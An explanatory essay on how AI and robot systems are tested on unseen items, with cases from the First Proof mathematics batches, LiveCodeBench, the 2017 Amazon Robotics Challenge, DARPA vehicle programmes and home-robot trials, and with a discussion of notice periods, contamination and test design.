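The team Numina won the first contest in 2024 by solving 29 of the 50 final problems, and a team from Nvidia won the second in 2025 by solving 34. The organisers deliberately made the second set harder, so the five extra problems probably understate the improvement.

Writing the problems lets the organisers control their difficulty, which the Konwinski Prize could not do because it relied on whatever faults programmers reported that spring. But the organisers must keep the problems secret for months. Olympiad problems also draw on well-known techniques, and developers can train on many thousands of earlier problems. A good score is strong evidence that a system can solve unseen competition problems, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of mathematics.

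### First Proof: from a week's notice to none

In 2026 a group of mathematicians tried giving both long notice and no notice of research questions. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posed ten questions that had come up in their own work. For each question they had an unpublished proof of about five pages or less. They posted the questions in early February with encrypted answers, which they unlocked on 13 February. The encryption kept the answers unreadable until then but let the authors commit to them in advance. They set no formal grading scheme and did not consider the questions a benchmark.

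A week was long enough for the system to change. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how staff tried the questions on a model that was still in training. The model solved questions 9 and 10 at the first attempt and, by the company's estimate, at least three more as training went on. Staff sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked promising. After hearing from experts, they asked it to expand parts of some proofs, and for some questions they chose the best of several attempts. OpenAI believed that five of its proofs had a high chance of being correct. It had at first included its proof for question 2 but withdrew that claim after reading the official comments.

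In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran two versions of a research agent on the unaltered questions and did not interact with either while it worked. For four questions, neither version offered a solution. The team claimed to have solved the other six, using its own expertise to help choose the better of the two answers to each. Individually, one version answered four questions correctly and the other five.

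The two companies' claims together cover eight questions, all except 1 and 3. The Harvard Mathematics Department gives a more cautious total of at least six.

#### The disputes over grading

The first dispute was about who had done the work. The rules excluded mathematical help from people, but Scientific American reported that several outside submissions seemed to come from week-long dialogues that mathematicians had checked. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, asked how anyone could judge how much the human and the machine had each contributed in such cases. Feng and colleagues also found the rules unclear. Reviewers in mathematics ordinarily ask authors to clarify steps, but at this level only an expert knows which steps to ask about.

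People also disagreed about what counts as a correct proof. Feng and colleagues took it to mean publishable after minor revisions. Of the seven experts who judged their answer to question 8, five accepted it and two thought it lacked necessary detail, but none found an error. According to Feng and colleagues, the experts agreed on the mathematics and differed only over how much detail a journal would let an author leave out.

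The total therefore depends on the voting rule. *RMA* (2026), a study of another mathematical agent on the same questions, counted a solution as correct only if all the experts assigned to it agreed. Under that rule, Google DeepMind's own panel would leave question 8 inconclusive, and the total would fall from six to five.

#### The later batches

For the second batch, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026, *First Proof Second Batch*) removed the notice period. They collected ten new problems, had the competing teams hand over their code, and ran it themselves with no human help and a limit of 24 hours for all ten problems. Every system had to use models that were publicly available by 28 May. The four systems were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt and three harnesses from universities, meaning software that calls such models many times and checks their work.

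At least two expert referees judged each solution without knowing which system had produced it. The organisers also drew a clearer line between minor and major revisions. A revision was minor if the referee was confident that a mathematician in the field could fix the error without anyone having to check the fix. Poor writing or missing citations could not lower a correct and comprehensible proof below the minor-revision grade.

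Seven of the ten problems had at least one solution that passed. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this total combines four systems and does not mean that any of them scored 70%. Nine of the survey's authors worked on one of the four. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* puts the best single system at six or seven.

The second batch also shows why unpublished problems are not necessarily novel. Richard Schwartz, a mathematician at Brown University, set a variant of a problem about paper Möbius bands that had been open for almost 50 years before he solved it. He rephrased it so that nobody could simply quote his published theorem. Three systems solved the variant, all by translating his published proof into the new setting, and some even copied the labels in his diagrams without citing him. The systems needed mathematical skill to see that the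 old proof would carry over, but the skill they showed was in adapting a known argument.

By contrast, no system made much progress on a problem in metric geometry that had taken Larry Guth of MIT about two weeks of part-time work. Williams said in Nature that the unsolved problems tended to be further from the existing literature and were not clearly harder. Ten problems are too few to settle this, and one result suggests otherwise. A problem about random processes had taken three specialists four to five weeks, and one system solved it with a different approach that impressed the referees.

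Systems did better on the third batch. First Proof (2026) tested five of them between 2 and 5 October, again with 24 hours and no human input. ProofCouncil, a harness from a team led from ETH Zürich, solved nine of the ten problems, up from seven in the second batch. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own, while OpenAI's entry in the second batch, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, had solved five. Every problem was solved by at least one system. A harness built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, solved none.

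Referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a proof could get full credit for its mathematics but lose marks for its citations. Only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately. For the first time, referees also deducted points for wrong answers, to encourage systems to give no answer when they had no proof.

These gains probably reflect better systems, but the batches are not a controlled comparison. The problems changed each time, and the maximum length of the human proofs rose from five pages to eight and then twelve. The effect of the week's notice can't be worked out from the first two batches either, because the models and the grading also changed. To measure it, the organisers would have to freeze a copy of a system before releasing the problems, let its developers work on the system for a week, and then score both versions on those problems.

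### Choosing items by date

A contest takes months to organise. Sorting public items by publication date is less work. A model's training cutoff is the date when its developers stopped collecting training text, so that text should not include anything published later.

LiveCodeBench (2024) applies this idea to programming. It collects problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records when each was published, so a tester can score a model only on problems newer than its cutoff. Comparing scores by publication date can also reveal memorisation. One DeepSeek model did much worse on LeetCode problems published from September 2023 onwards, around the time of its release. Its scores did not drop similarly on problems from the other sites, so the model had probably seen many of LeetCode's older problems in training.

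LiveBench, also from 2024, covers mathematics, reasoning, language and several other subjects. It takes questions from recent competitions, research papers and news articles, and its makers planned to replace about a sixth of them each month. Abouzaid and colleagues describe a similar test, RealMath, which draws its questions from papers posted after the training cutoff of the models being tested.

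Comparing two models fairly requires items that neither has seen. If one model finished training in January and the other in June, those items must come from after June. Each published item can become training data for later models, so the test's makers have to keep adding new ones.

A newly published item can still draw on material that was already public. The first set of First Proof questions had never appeared in public, but Martin Hairer, who set question 1, had earlier posted a short sketch of a proof on his home page. GPT-5.2 Pro found the sketch and cited it as a detailed proof. Question 9 was a variant of a theorem published in 2024, and the main idea in the best machine answer to question 10 was in an older paper. All three questions would have passed a check of publication dates. Information about test data can also become public. Sculley and colleagues recall a Kaggle contest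 on earthquake prediction in which a few teams found a research paper that described the test data and used it to their advantage.

The cutoff may also be unreliable. Developers can train a model on newer material after the main collection of text has ended, or update the model without changing its name. If the model can search the web during the test, it can find material published after the cutoff.

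Even if the cutoff is accurate and an item was published after it, the item may be of a familiar kind. Contest sites publish problems in much the same style all year, and developers can practise on past problems. A recent publication date is therefore evidence that an item is held out, but not that it is novel.

Sculley and colleagues propose a stricter rule that treats a test as leaked as soon as anyone has put it online or sent it to a model over a network. By that standard, every LiveCodeBench problem counts as leaked the day it is published, and each First Proof batch can be used for only one run. They want testers to repeat the procedure with new items, as CASP does, and accept that nobody can reproduce an earlier result exactly.

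### Matching the notice period to the claim

For the office agent, the claim was that it "can use software it has never seen". The developers should therefore hand over the agent before they see any of the new programs. If the company normally sends an engineer to set up the agent for each customer, though, a test with an afternoon's notice would be closer to what customers get. The tester would then have to report the result as the work of the agent and the engineer. The same choice arises in the other tests:

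| Notice period | What developers can still do | What the score means |
|---|---|---|
| None, with items that appear after the deadline (Konwinski Prize) | Nothing to the system; beforehand, practise on older items of the same kind | How a frozen system handles later items of that kind |
| None, with items written earlier and kept secret (AI Mathematical Olympiad, later First Proof batches) | The same | The same, if the secret held |
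| A start clock for the program alone (General Game Playing) | Nothing; the program can analyse the rules and practise | How well the system prepares for and plays a new game by itself |
| About two hours (DARPA Grand Challenges) | Plan by hand and adjust settings | What the team and its system can do together at short notice |
| A week (first First Proof batch) | Train further, retry, consult experts and select answers | What the organisation can do with its system; the system's own share is unclear without full records |
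| Days to months, with the answers unavailable (CASP, CAFA) | Anything except look up the answers | How accurate a method is in its makers' hands, or on its own where people may not step in |
| None intended, with public items newer than the training cutoff (LiveCodeBench, LiveBench) | Practise on older items; train later versions on the test items themselves | How a model handles recent items of a familiar kind, if the cutoff is accurate |

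## The 2017 Amazon Robotics Challenge

In July 2017, sixteen teams competed in Nagoya, Japan, with robots that moved retail goods between containers. Half of the goods in each run were new to the teams, who had less than an hour to prepare for these items before their robots had to work alone. Several teams later published what they did in that time, so readers can ask how much of a score on new items was due to the robot and how much to the people who prepared it.

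### From known items to new ones

Amazon held the contest three times, from 2015 to 2017, and more than 50 teams entered, according to Causo, Durham and colleagues (2020) in *Advances on Robotic Item Picking*. In 2015, a robot had 20 minutes to take twelve items from a warehouse shelf (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016, *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge*). All twelve came from a set of 25 products the teams already knew. A team from KTH in Stockholm took about 40 pictures of each product and built a 3D model of it for their vision system. The team also knew in advance that two of the products were too big for their gripper.

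For 2016, Amazon promised qualifying teams a practice shelf and a stock of items, according to the announcement by RoboCup, the robotics event that hosted the contest. The extra points that year were for picking from crowded bins. jsk-apc's *APC2016 rules*, a summary by one of the teams, lists 10 points for picking an item from a bin that held one or two items, and 20 points if the bin held five or more.

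In 2017, Amazon gave teams a set of 40 items several months ahead, and half the items in each run came from that set. Teams first saw the other half 45 minutes before the run, according to the winning team's paper, *Cartman* (Morrison, Tow et al., 2017). They received the items, the weight and dimensions of each one, and a few photographs.

The exact length of the notice period is slightly uncertain. *Robotic Pick-and-Place of Novel Objects in Clutter with Multi-Affordance Grasping* (Zeng, Song and colleagues, 2017) says that the new items arrived only 30 minutes before the run. A diagram in Okada's *Development of Autonomous Stowing and Picking Warehouse Robot* (2018) shows a 45-minute period with 30 minutes for collecting data, which may explain the difference.

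Comparing the 2016 and 2017 results does not show how much the new items hurt the robots' performance. The Robot Report, a trade publication, reports that the 2016 winner made about 100 picks an hour with a 17% failure rate. Morrison and colleagues report about 120 picks an hour for their own 2017 robot, against about 400 for a person. But the 2017 teams could design their own storage containers, while earlier teams had to reach into Amazon's shelves, so easier storage may have offset the harder items.

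### The tasks and the points

Each team had two separate tasks, and the best eight went on to a final. Okada gives the points:

| Task | What the robot had to do in 15 minutes | Points for a known item | Points for a new item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stow | Move 20 jumbled items from a plastic tote into storage and report where each one went | 5 | 10 |
| Pick | Find 10 ordered items among 32 in storage and put each in the right one of three boxes | 10 | 20 |

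In the stow task, teams lost 5 points for misreporting an item's location, 15 for dropping an item on the floor and 20 for serious damage. A team whose robot stowed everything earned a point for every five seconds left. In the pick task, teams lost 15 points for using the wrong box or packing an item that had not been ordered.

The final combined the stowing and picking tasks. The team placed 16 items in storage by hand, and the judges then rearranged them vigorously. The robot stowed 16 more items from a tote, then picked ten from the whole collection. The team could not alter the robot or the storage between the two tasks.

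New items earned double points, which gave the teams a good reason to prepare for them, but total scores don't show how well the teams handled them. One team scored 110 points in the stow task. Ignoring penalties, it could have stowed all ten known items and six new ones, or two known items and all ten new ones. Amazon's *Australian Centre for Robotic Vision from Australia Wins Grand Championship* (2017) lists placings and prizes but not points, and doesn't separate results for known and new items. Readers have to look for that breakdown in the teams' papers.

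### ACRV: seven photographs of each item

The Australian Centre for Robotic Vision (ACRV) won the final with Cartman, a robot that hung from a frame and moved along three axes. It carried a suction cup and a two-plate gripper. To find objects in a pile, it used RefineNet, a neural network that labels every pixel of a camera image with the item it shows. The team had trained the network on about 200 pictures of cluttered containers holding the known items.

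When the new items arrived, a person put two of them into the tote, one in each half, under the robot's camera. The person repositioned the items seven times, and the camera took a picture each time. Software separated the items from the background, and someone checked each outline and corrected it if necessary. The team added these pictures to the old ones and trained the network further until shortly before the run.

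For the ten new items in the stow task, this procedure meant 35 pictures of two items each. Capture took about seven minutes, which is one picture every 12 seconds. Each pass through the training data took about 130 seconds, and the team usually had time for 13:

$$7 \text{ min} + 13 \times 130 \text{ s} \approx 7 \text{ min} + 28 \text{ min} = 35 \text{ min}.$$

That left almost ten minutes, enough to repeat the capture if something went wrong. Even with only 30 minutes in total, the team would have had time for ten passes. A team member quoted in MathWorks' *A unique robot takes home big prize in the Amazon Robotics Challenge* (2017) describes the choice of seven pictures as a trade-off between collecting data and training on it. More pictures would have helped only a little.

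The network scored 0.62 out of 1 on 67 test pictures similar to those in the contest. The measure penalises a label on the wrong pixels more than a missing label on the right ones, because a robot that acts on a wrong label will probably grasp the wrong place. The pictures mixed known and new items, and Morrison and colleagues report a single score for both. The network did better when fewer items were in view, so in the stow task Cartman took the items at the top of the pile first.

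Morrison and colleagues also ran Cartman for a full day on 17 items, four of them from outside Amazon's known set. It succeeded in 622 of 863 grasps (72%). The items it struggled with most were from the known set. A pair of scissors accounted for 40% of the failed grasps, and the team had left out a wire-mesh cup because Cartman could not pick it up when it lay on its side. An item's shape evidently mattered more for Cartman than whether the team had first seen it months or minutes earlier.

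In the final, Cartman stowed 14 of the 16 items and picked all nine of the ordered items available to it, for 272 points. Morrison and colleagues credit this mainly to its recovery from errors. The robot used scales under each container to check whether the item it had lifted had the right weight. If not, it looked for another item on the list with that weight, or held the object up to a second camera. When it couldn't see an ordered item, it moved other things out of the way.

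### NimbRo: synthetic piles

The University of Bonn's team, NimbRo Picking, also retrained a version of RefineNet, but prepared its pictures differently. *Fast Object Learning and Dual-arm Coordination for Cluttered Stowing, Picking, and Packing* (Schwarz, Lenz and colleagues, 2018) describes a turntable that took 20 pictures of an item in ten seconds. A person set each item down in three positions, producing 60 pictures in about a minute.

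An object alone on a turntable looks different from one half buried in a tote. The team's software therefore cut the new items out of their pictures and pasted five at a time, at random and overlapping, onto photographs of real containers. The software made a new scene for every training step. Training could begin immediately with Amazon's photographs, and the team added the turntable pictures over about 20 minutes.

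After the contest, Schwarz and colleagues labelled the camera images from their final by hand and repeated the training with parts of the method removed. They scored each version by the overlap between the network's outline of an item and the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Pictures of the new items | Items pasted into each scene | Background | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turntable | Five | Full containers | 0.720 |
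| Turntable | One | Full containers | 0.642 |
| Amazon's photographs only | Five | Full containers | 0.571 |
| Turntable | One | Empty totes | 0.375 |

The difference between 0.720 and 0.571 is a rare measurement of how much a notice period helps. Training on Amazon's photographs doesn't require the items themselves, so the extra 0.149 came from having the items in hand. The average also covers known items, so if half the items were new and the known ones were unaffected, the gain on the new ones was about 0.3. Schwarz and colleagues suggest that the turntable helped because it showed each item from more angles and against the same red as the tote. Amazon could have taken such pictures itself, which would have left the teams much less to do.

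NimbRo's results varied widely between tasks. The evening before its stow run, a short circuit destroyed the control computer. The team made several mistakes while rushing to set up a new one, and the robot ran with the wrong item weights. Because it compared the weight of every object it lifted with the listed weight, it put nearly all of them back. The next day it picked all ten ordered items and came second in the pick task with 245 points.

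In the final, NimbRo stowed 14 of 16 items and picked eight of a possible nine, for 235 points. The University of Bonn's *NimbRo Picking* (2017) says the ninth was a mesh cup, which the robot grasped and then put back after a failed weight check. This was probably the same cup that Cartman could not pick up when it was lying on its side. If so, the only available item that NimbRo failed to deliver was one the team had known about for months.

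### MIT-Princeton: grasp first, then identify

The joint team from MIT and Princeton did not retrain anything during the notice period. Its robot picked up each object before identifying it, so the choice of where to grasp did not depend on what the object was. One set of neural networks estimated, for each point in an image of the pile, how likely a suction cup or gripper was to succeed there. These networks were trained on 1,837 images in which people had labelled good and bad places to grasp. The gripper's network was not stable in time for the contest, so the robot used a hand-written program there that chose places for the gripper by detecting hill-like shapes.

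The robot then held the object in front of other cameras, away from the clutter, and compared it with the product photographs of all the candidates. Two networks turned the camera image and each photograph into lists of 2,048 numbers, and the software chose the photograph whose list was closest to the camera image's. The team had trained this comparison only on known items, and needed only product photographs to add a new one.

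The paper by Zeng and colleagues measures recognition separately for known and new objects, unlike the ACRV and NimbRo papers. In each trial the software had to choose among 20 products, ten known and ten new, so a random guess would be right 5% of the time.

| Method | Known objects | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| General image network, not trained on the contest items | 27.2% | 52.6% |
| Network specialised for known objects | 99.7% | 29.5% |
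| Network specialised for new objects | 56.8% | 82.1% |
| Combined system, which first judges whether the object is known | 93.6% | 77.5% |

If the team had tested only on known objects, it would have chosen the second method, which was almost perfect on those but worse on new objects than any other method it tried. The combined system is somewhat less accurate on known objects but does better on new ones. Zeng and colleagues report 88.6% accuracy for the combined system on a mixture of known and new objects, but the two figures in the table give that average only if about 69% of the test images showed known objects. With equal shares of known and new objects, as in the contest, the average would be about 86%.

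The combined system's accuracy was 16 points lower on new objects, but the effect of unfamiliarity was probably larger than that. The general image network had not been trained on objects from either group, and it was right almost twice as often on the new ones, so the new objects must have been easier to tell apart, at least for that network.

In the contest itself, the robot stowed all 20 items, which no other team managed. It identified every object correctly and needed 24 attempts with suction and eight with the gripper. There is no official breakdown by known and new objects, but a perfect run means ten out of ten for both. Zeng and colleagues do not say which group the 12 failed attempts involved. They also note that the weights from Amazon brought recognition close to perfect, so the run is not evidence that matching photographs alone would have been enough.

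The method suited the stow task, in which every item has to move and the order hardly matters. It suited picking less well, because the robot might lift many objects before finding one that a customer had ordered, so the team added software to track where the robot had put each object. The team scored 115 points in the final and came fifth, with no penalties.

### NAIST-Panasonic: a vote among simpler methods

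The team from the Nara Institute of Science and Technology (NAIST) and Panasonic used deep learning only for the known items. It had trained its network on about 8,000 hand-labelled photographs, and Okada explains that the team thought 45 minutes was too short to collect pictures of the new items and retrain the network. The network could still detect an unfamiliar object but couldn't identify it.

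The robot then lifted the object into a space with four cameras. Several simpler programs compared its colour, shape, size and weight with the records, and each gave a confidence for every candidate. A weighted vote determined the final answer. Two of the programs used only the weights and dimensions that Amazon supplied, so they needed no new pictures.

In its two official pick runs, the robot examined 19 objects this way and identified all of them correctly, including the new ones. Each examination took about five seconds, so the team skipped it in the stow task to move more items, accepting a few penalties for misidentifying them. The team scored 110 points in the stow task and 80 in the pick task and reached the final, where it scored 90 and finished sixth.

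### How far the results can be compared

Morrison and colleagues watched the videos of the final and counted how often each robot's grasps succeeded:

| Team | How it dealt with new items | Successful grasps in the final | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACRV | Retrained on seven pictures of each | 33 of 52 (63%) | 272 |
| NimbRo | Retrained on synthetic piles | 33 of 57 (58%) | 235 |
| MIT-Princeton | Matched the held object to product photographs | 43 of 65 (66%) | 115 |
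| NAIST-Panasonic | Let several simple methods vote | 21 of 43 (49%) | 90 |

The two teams that retrained came first and second, but this is weak evidence that retraining helped, because the robots also differed in their arms, grippers, storage and planning software. MIT-Princeton grasped slightly more reliably than either team but finished far behind both. IFL PiRo, another finalist, succeeded in 78% of its grasps but scored only 30 points because it collected seven penalties while moving 14 items.

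The placings also changed from task to task. MIT-Princeton won the stow task and came fifth in the final. Nanyang Technological University from Singapore won the pick task and came third in the final. ACRV was fifth after the pick task, according to the Australian manufacturing group AMTIL. Each team received a different set of items, which Amazon had tried to make equally difficult. With ten to twenty objects in a task, luck can easily change the order.

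IITK-TCS (2017), a team from the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur and Tata Consultancy Services, reports that its robot could not pick up the last two of the 20 items in the stow task, so it must have picked up at least eight of the ten new ones. Together with MIT-Princeton's perfect stow run and NimbRo's perfect pick run, this is good evidence that new items were no great obstacle for the better teams, though it does not show how much of that success was due to the robots themselves.

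### What people did in the 45 minutes

Some of the human work, such as turning ACRV's items under the camera, only involved moving things and required no decisions that a machine couldn't have made. Other steps required judgement. ACRV's robot used suction unless someone had told it to use the gripper, so a person had to look at each new object and decide how the robot should hold it. The team chose the gripper for porous or soft items such as gloves and marbles. NimbRo's members could adjust the settings that separated an item from its background, and sometimes needed to for objects with red parts.

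MIT-Princeton's robot used a planning program that chose between suction and a gripper by general rules, such as favouring suction for the first three minutes. Nobody had to decide how to hold each new item, so the team's stow result comes closest to a test of a frozen system, although the robot still had Amazon's photographs of the items and their weights.

Those weights made recognition much easier than it sounds. A robot in the contest only had to match an unfamiliar object to an entry on a short list, which gave the weight of every entry. If no two candidates weigh nearly the same, a set of scales can identify the object without a camera. In NimbRo's failed stow run, the robot rejected objects it had successfully lifted because the weights in a table were wrong, which shows how heavily a robot could depend on this information.

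This was fair, because a warehouse would have the same information. Amazon wanted to know whether a robotics team could quickly add new products to a working system, and the contest tested that well. Whether a robot can handle unfamiliar objects by itself is a separate question, and only some of the results help answer it.

### How new the items were

The held-out items were retail goods of the same general kinds as the 40 that teams had practised with. Morrison and colleagues designed their suction cup and gripper around the known items, and the same tools worked well enough on the new ones to win. For their day-long test, they chose four unfamiliar objects intended to resemble Amazon's new items: a stuffed monkey, a metal pet bowl, a scrubbing brush and squeaky balls.

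The NimbRo team expected objects that a robot could grasp only in particular ways, so it built a network to work out exactly how an item was lying. The team never needed the network in the contest, because a simple rule found a good grasp on everything the robot encountered. The rule aimed for a point well inside the item's outline or near its centre of mass.

The novelty was therefore mostly visual. A new box of biscuits has an unfamiliar label, but a suction cup holds it like any other box. In Chollet's terms, developers could foresee almost everything about the new items except their appearance, which they had 45 minutes to learn. The contest supports a claim about new kinds of retail goods, but it provides little evidence about objects that need a different grip, such as a full glass of water or a tangle of cable.

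Amazon could have learned more from the same robots with two changes to the procedure. First, it could have published how many known and new items each robot handled, and how many attempts failed on each kind. The judges must have known which items were new, because the points depended on it. Second, it could have run each robot twice on comparable sets of new items, once with only the data files and once after the team had used its 45 minutes. The difference between the two runs would have measured the team's contribution to the whole task, as NimbRo's comparison did for recognition.

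### What lasted

In 2017, the contest's final year, teams had only 45 minutes to prepare for new items, which made some methods from earlier years impractical. In 2016 NimbRo had labelled pictures of entire totes and shelves by hand, which would have taken far longer than that. The MIT-Princeton team had previously identified each object and worked out its position before planning a grasp. Zeng and colleagues, who were on that team, found that grasping first was faster and more reliable, so for stowing they gave up the older method even for known items.

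Cartman's 120 picks an hour were less than a third of what a person can do, so winning in Nagoya did not mean a robot was ready for a warehouse. The retraining methods also scaled poorly. Zeng and colleagues estimate that a warehouse or service robot may encounter tens to thousands of new objects a day. At NimbRo's rate of one minute per item, a thousand objects would take nearly 17 hours on one turntable, and retraining would add hours more. Matching objects to photographs avoids that work because sellers already have pictures of their products.

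The MIT-Princeton team published its code, data and trained networks. It also chose not to retrain, which is closer to how researchers now test robot models. In VIMA-Bench, for example, researchers test the model on new objects with no notice period and don't choose a gripper for it.

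## Robot tests on unseen courses and in unseen homes

In Nagoya, the teams brought their own robots and storage containers, and only the goods were new. A tester can also withhold the place where a robot has to work, or the job it has to do. A vehicle may have to cross ground its developers have never visited, or a household robot may have to work in a kitchen it has never been in. A new place differs from the training sites in many ways at once, including some the tester never thought of.

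### LAGR: identical vehicles on new ground

In 2004, DARPA began the Learning Applied to Ground Vehicles (LAGR) programme for robots that find their own way across rough country. The Grand Challenge teams had a route file, and because they built their own vehicles, a good result could come from the software or the hardware. For LAGR, DARPA ordered identical 100-kilogram vehicles with stereo cameras and gave two to each of eight teams. After three months of practice, the teams sent in their code every month, and a government crew ran it on a vehicle of the same type.

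The crew chose a new course of about 100 metres for each test. Developers did not see it beforehand and received full logs afterwards. About 70% of the tests took place at Fort Belvoir, an army base in Virginia, and the others in New Hampshire and Texas. After a few months, the teams must have had a good idea of what to expect in Virginia, even on a new course.

Changing the course every month makes scores hard to compare, because one course may be harder than the next. DARPA dealt with this by running a standard program, the state of the art in 2004, over every course. A team's score was its speed relative to that program:

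$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{team's average speed}}{\text{standard program's average speed}}.$$

Suppose the standard program averages 0.5 metres a second on one course and 0.25 on a harder one. A team that averages 0.8 on the first and 0.4 on the second scores 1.6 on both, although it was half as fast on the second.

The correction works only to the extent that a course is hard for both programs in the same way. If the standard program spends half its time stuck in a dead end, a program that avoids the dead end will score 2 without driving any faster. DARPA wanted vehicles that could avoid dead ends, but the score depends heavily on how many the crew puts in the course.

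To reach the second phase, a team had to be 10% faster than the standard program in two of the last three tests. All eight teams passed, at 1.2 to 2.2 times the standard program's speed. DARPA had deliberately set the threshold low so that teams could try risky methods.

A sister programme, Learning Locomotion, tested small four-legged robots on manufactured boards that imitated rough ground. DARPA used each new board for a test and then gave it to the teams for practice. Boards were expensive, so the testers sometimes had to reuse one. They usually turned or tilted the familiar board so that a memorised sequence of steps would not work.

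DARPA later used much the same method for larger vehicles in a programme called RACER. DARPA's *Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency* describes how the agency supplied the vehicles and hosted the tests on varied terrain around the country. The eighth and last test took place at Fort Irwin in California, according to DARPA's *RACER finish line*.

### A surprise task for robots and their operators

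The DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster robots, withheld one task and details of the course from the teams. In the 2015 finals, each robot had an hour for eight tasks, such as driving a car, opening a door and cutting a hole in a wall. The withheld task, the eighth, was to throw a switch on the first day and to move a plug from one socket to another on the second.

DARPA released far less detail about the tasks for the finals because of its experience with the 2013 trials. It had published every detail of the trial tasks, down to the angle of the cinder blocks and the force needed to turn each valve. According to IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Announces Tasks for DRC Finals*, some teams, including SCHAFT, used those details to complete most of the tasks on their own before the trials.

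Human operators supervised the robots remotely during the surprise task, over a connection that DARPA deliberately degraded, according to *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, the official account. An operator knows at a glance what a plug is for, so the task tested how well a team and its robot could handle an unrehearsed job together. It provides little evidence of what the robot could have worked out by itself.

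Of the 23 teams that competed, 19 scored points and ten scored more than half the available points, according to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy*. Crowe (2015), in *Why So Many Robots Struggled with the DARPA Challenge*, reports that only three teams completed all eight tasks.

These totals do not measure how much trouble the surprise caused. Each team made at most two attempts at a surprise task, one at the switch and one at the plug, and only its better run counted. A plug probably needs more precise movements than a switch, so two teams with the same total may have passed different tests. Familiar tasks could also go wrong. *RoboSimian Drives, Walks and Drills in Robotics Finals*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes how the lab's robot completed seven tasks on the first day but lost a lot of time on the second because it had left part of a painted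 circle on the wall it was cutting.

### From one apartment to three homes

In the HomeRobot challenge at the 2023 NeurIPS conference, household robots had to find and move objects that their instructions named in ordinary words, not from a fixed list. The organisers held back a real apartment for testing. *Towards Open-World Mobile Manipulation in Homes* (Yenamandra, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) presents the lessons of the contest.

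A single held-out apartment prevents developers from memorising the test site, but the result may not hold in other homes. Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of its attempts in half of all homes, and in 20% in the other half, where the drawers are stiff. Its average across homes is 50%, but a tester who uses one apartment will get a result near 80% or near 20%, even after a thousand attempts. More attempts make the estimate for that apartment more precise, but the tester needs more homes to estimate the average.

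In 2025, the American start-up Physical Intelligence tested π0.5, a model that controls a wheeled robot with two arms, in three real homes. The company had trained the model on about 400 hours of data from such robots doing housework in around 100 homes, and on far more data from other robots and the web (Black, Brown and colleagues, *π0.5*, 2025). None of the data came from the test homes, but the tasks were familiar from training and included putting dishes in a sink, clothes in a laundry basket and an item in a drawer.

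The company chose the homes and ran ten trials of each task, with points for each step. In the drawer task, the robot earned a point each for picking up the item, opening the drawer, putting the item in and closing the drawer, so a robot that did everything except close the drawer scored 75%. Black and colleagues show the scores from the real homes in a chart and describe the robot as consistently successful.

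They also tested whether the robot could pick a named object out of five and put it in a drawer or sink, in kitchens it had not seen. The company's summary, Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), gives success rates for the full model and for versions trained without some of the data:

| Training data | Familiar kinds of object | Unfamiliar kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
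| Without pictures and text from the web | 82% | 74% |
| Without laboratory data from other robots | 67% | 49% |
| Without data from stationary arms in other homes | 57% | 31% |

The full model did better on the unfamiliar objects, which included a funnel, a pill bottle and safety goggles. This doesn't show that novelty helped, because the test with unfamiliar objects used only the drawer, while the test with familiar objects used both the drawer and the sink. The unfamiliar objects may also have been easier to pick up.

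Leaving out the web data lowered performance by 20 points on unfamiliar objects but by only one point on familiar ones. Black and colleagues suspect that the model learns from the web data about objects the robots never handled. If so, a funnel that the robots had never handled was probably not new to the model, which may have been trained on pictures of funnels.

To measure how much additional training homes helped, Black and colleagues trained versions of the model with data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. They gave every version the same number of distinct examples, so that only the number of locations varied. They tested each version in furnished mock rooms, where they could keep conditions steady. Scores generally rose with the number of locations.

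They also trained a model on data from the test rooms themselves, and the version trained on 104 locations did about as well. This is good evidence that the rooms being new no longer hurt the model's performance much. However, their standard comparison used only 40 trials per model, so it could have missed a difference of five or ten points.

Physical Intelligence has since introduced π0.7, a robot model designed to recombine skills from training, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Testing whether it can do this requires new combinations of skills more than new homes.

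### When the developer chooses the home

In the example of the stiff drawers, three homes picked at random would all be easy ones only one time in eight. A developer who chooses the homes can pick three easy ones and report 80%. The report would still be truthful, since the robot had never been in any of them.

Developers know which household features give their robot trouble, so they could avoid test homes that have them. Black and colleagues say that π0.5 had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and with cabinets that were physically hard for the robot to open. A quick look around a kitchen would reveal both. There is no evidence that the company screened out such homes, but readers have to trust that it didn't.

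A developer can also make the test easier without meaning to. Employees may offer their own homes, which could resemble the homes where the company collected its training data. Whoever sets up a trial decides where the robot starts, which cup to put on the counter and whether to clear the floor. If the robot fails in one home, the developer can collect more data on that kind of kitchen and test the robot again in another home. The second home is also unseen, but the developer has used the first to tune the system, which is a form of adaptive overfitting.

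Comparing the model with one trained on the test rooms shows how much worse it does because the rooms are new, but not whether the rooms are typical. In an easy room, both models do well and the gap between them is small.

A fair test of the company's table-clearing robot would start with a list of volunteers' homes compiled by someone outside the company. That person picks homes from the list at random, and the company must report every home it enters, including those where it gave up. The residents set the table as they normally would. If the robot can't work in homes with stairs or thick carpets, the company should say so before the homes are picked, and the result then applies only to homes without them.

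### RoboArena: each tester chooses a scene

In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), testers at seven universities set up their own scenes with whatever they had, wrote their own instructions, and ran two robot-control models on each task, one after the other. Every tester used the same type of robot arm on a movable table. A central server picked the two models at random and hid their identities from the tester. The tester scored each model's progress from 0 to 100, said which was better and explained why.

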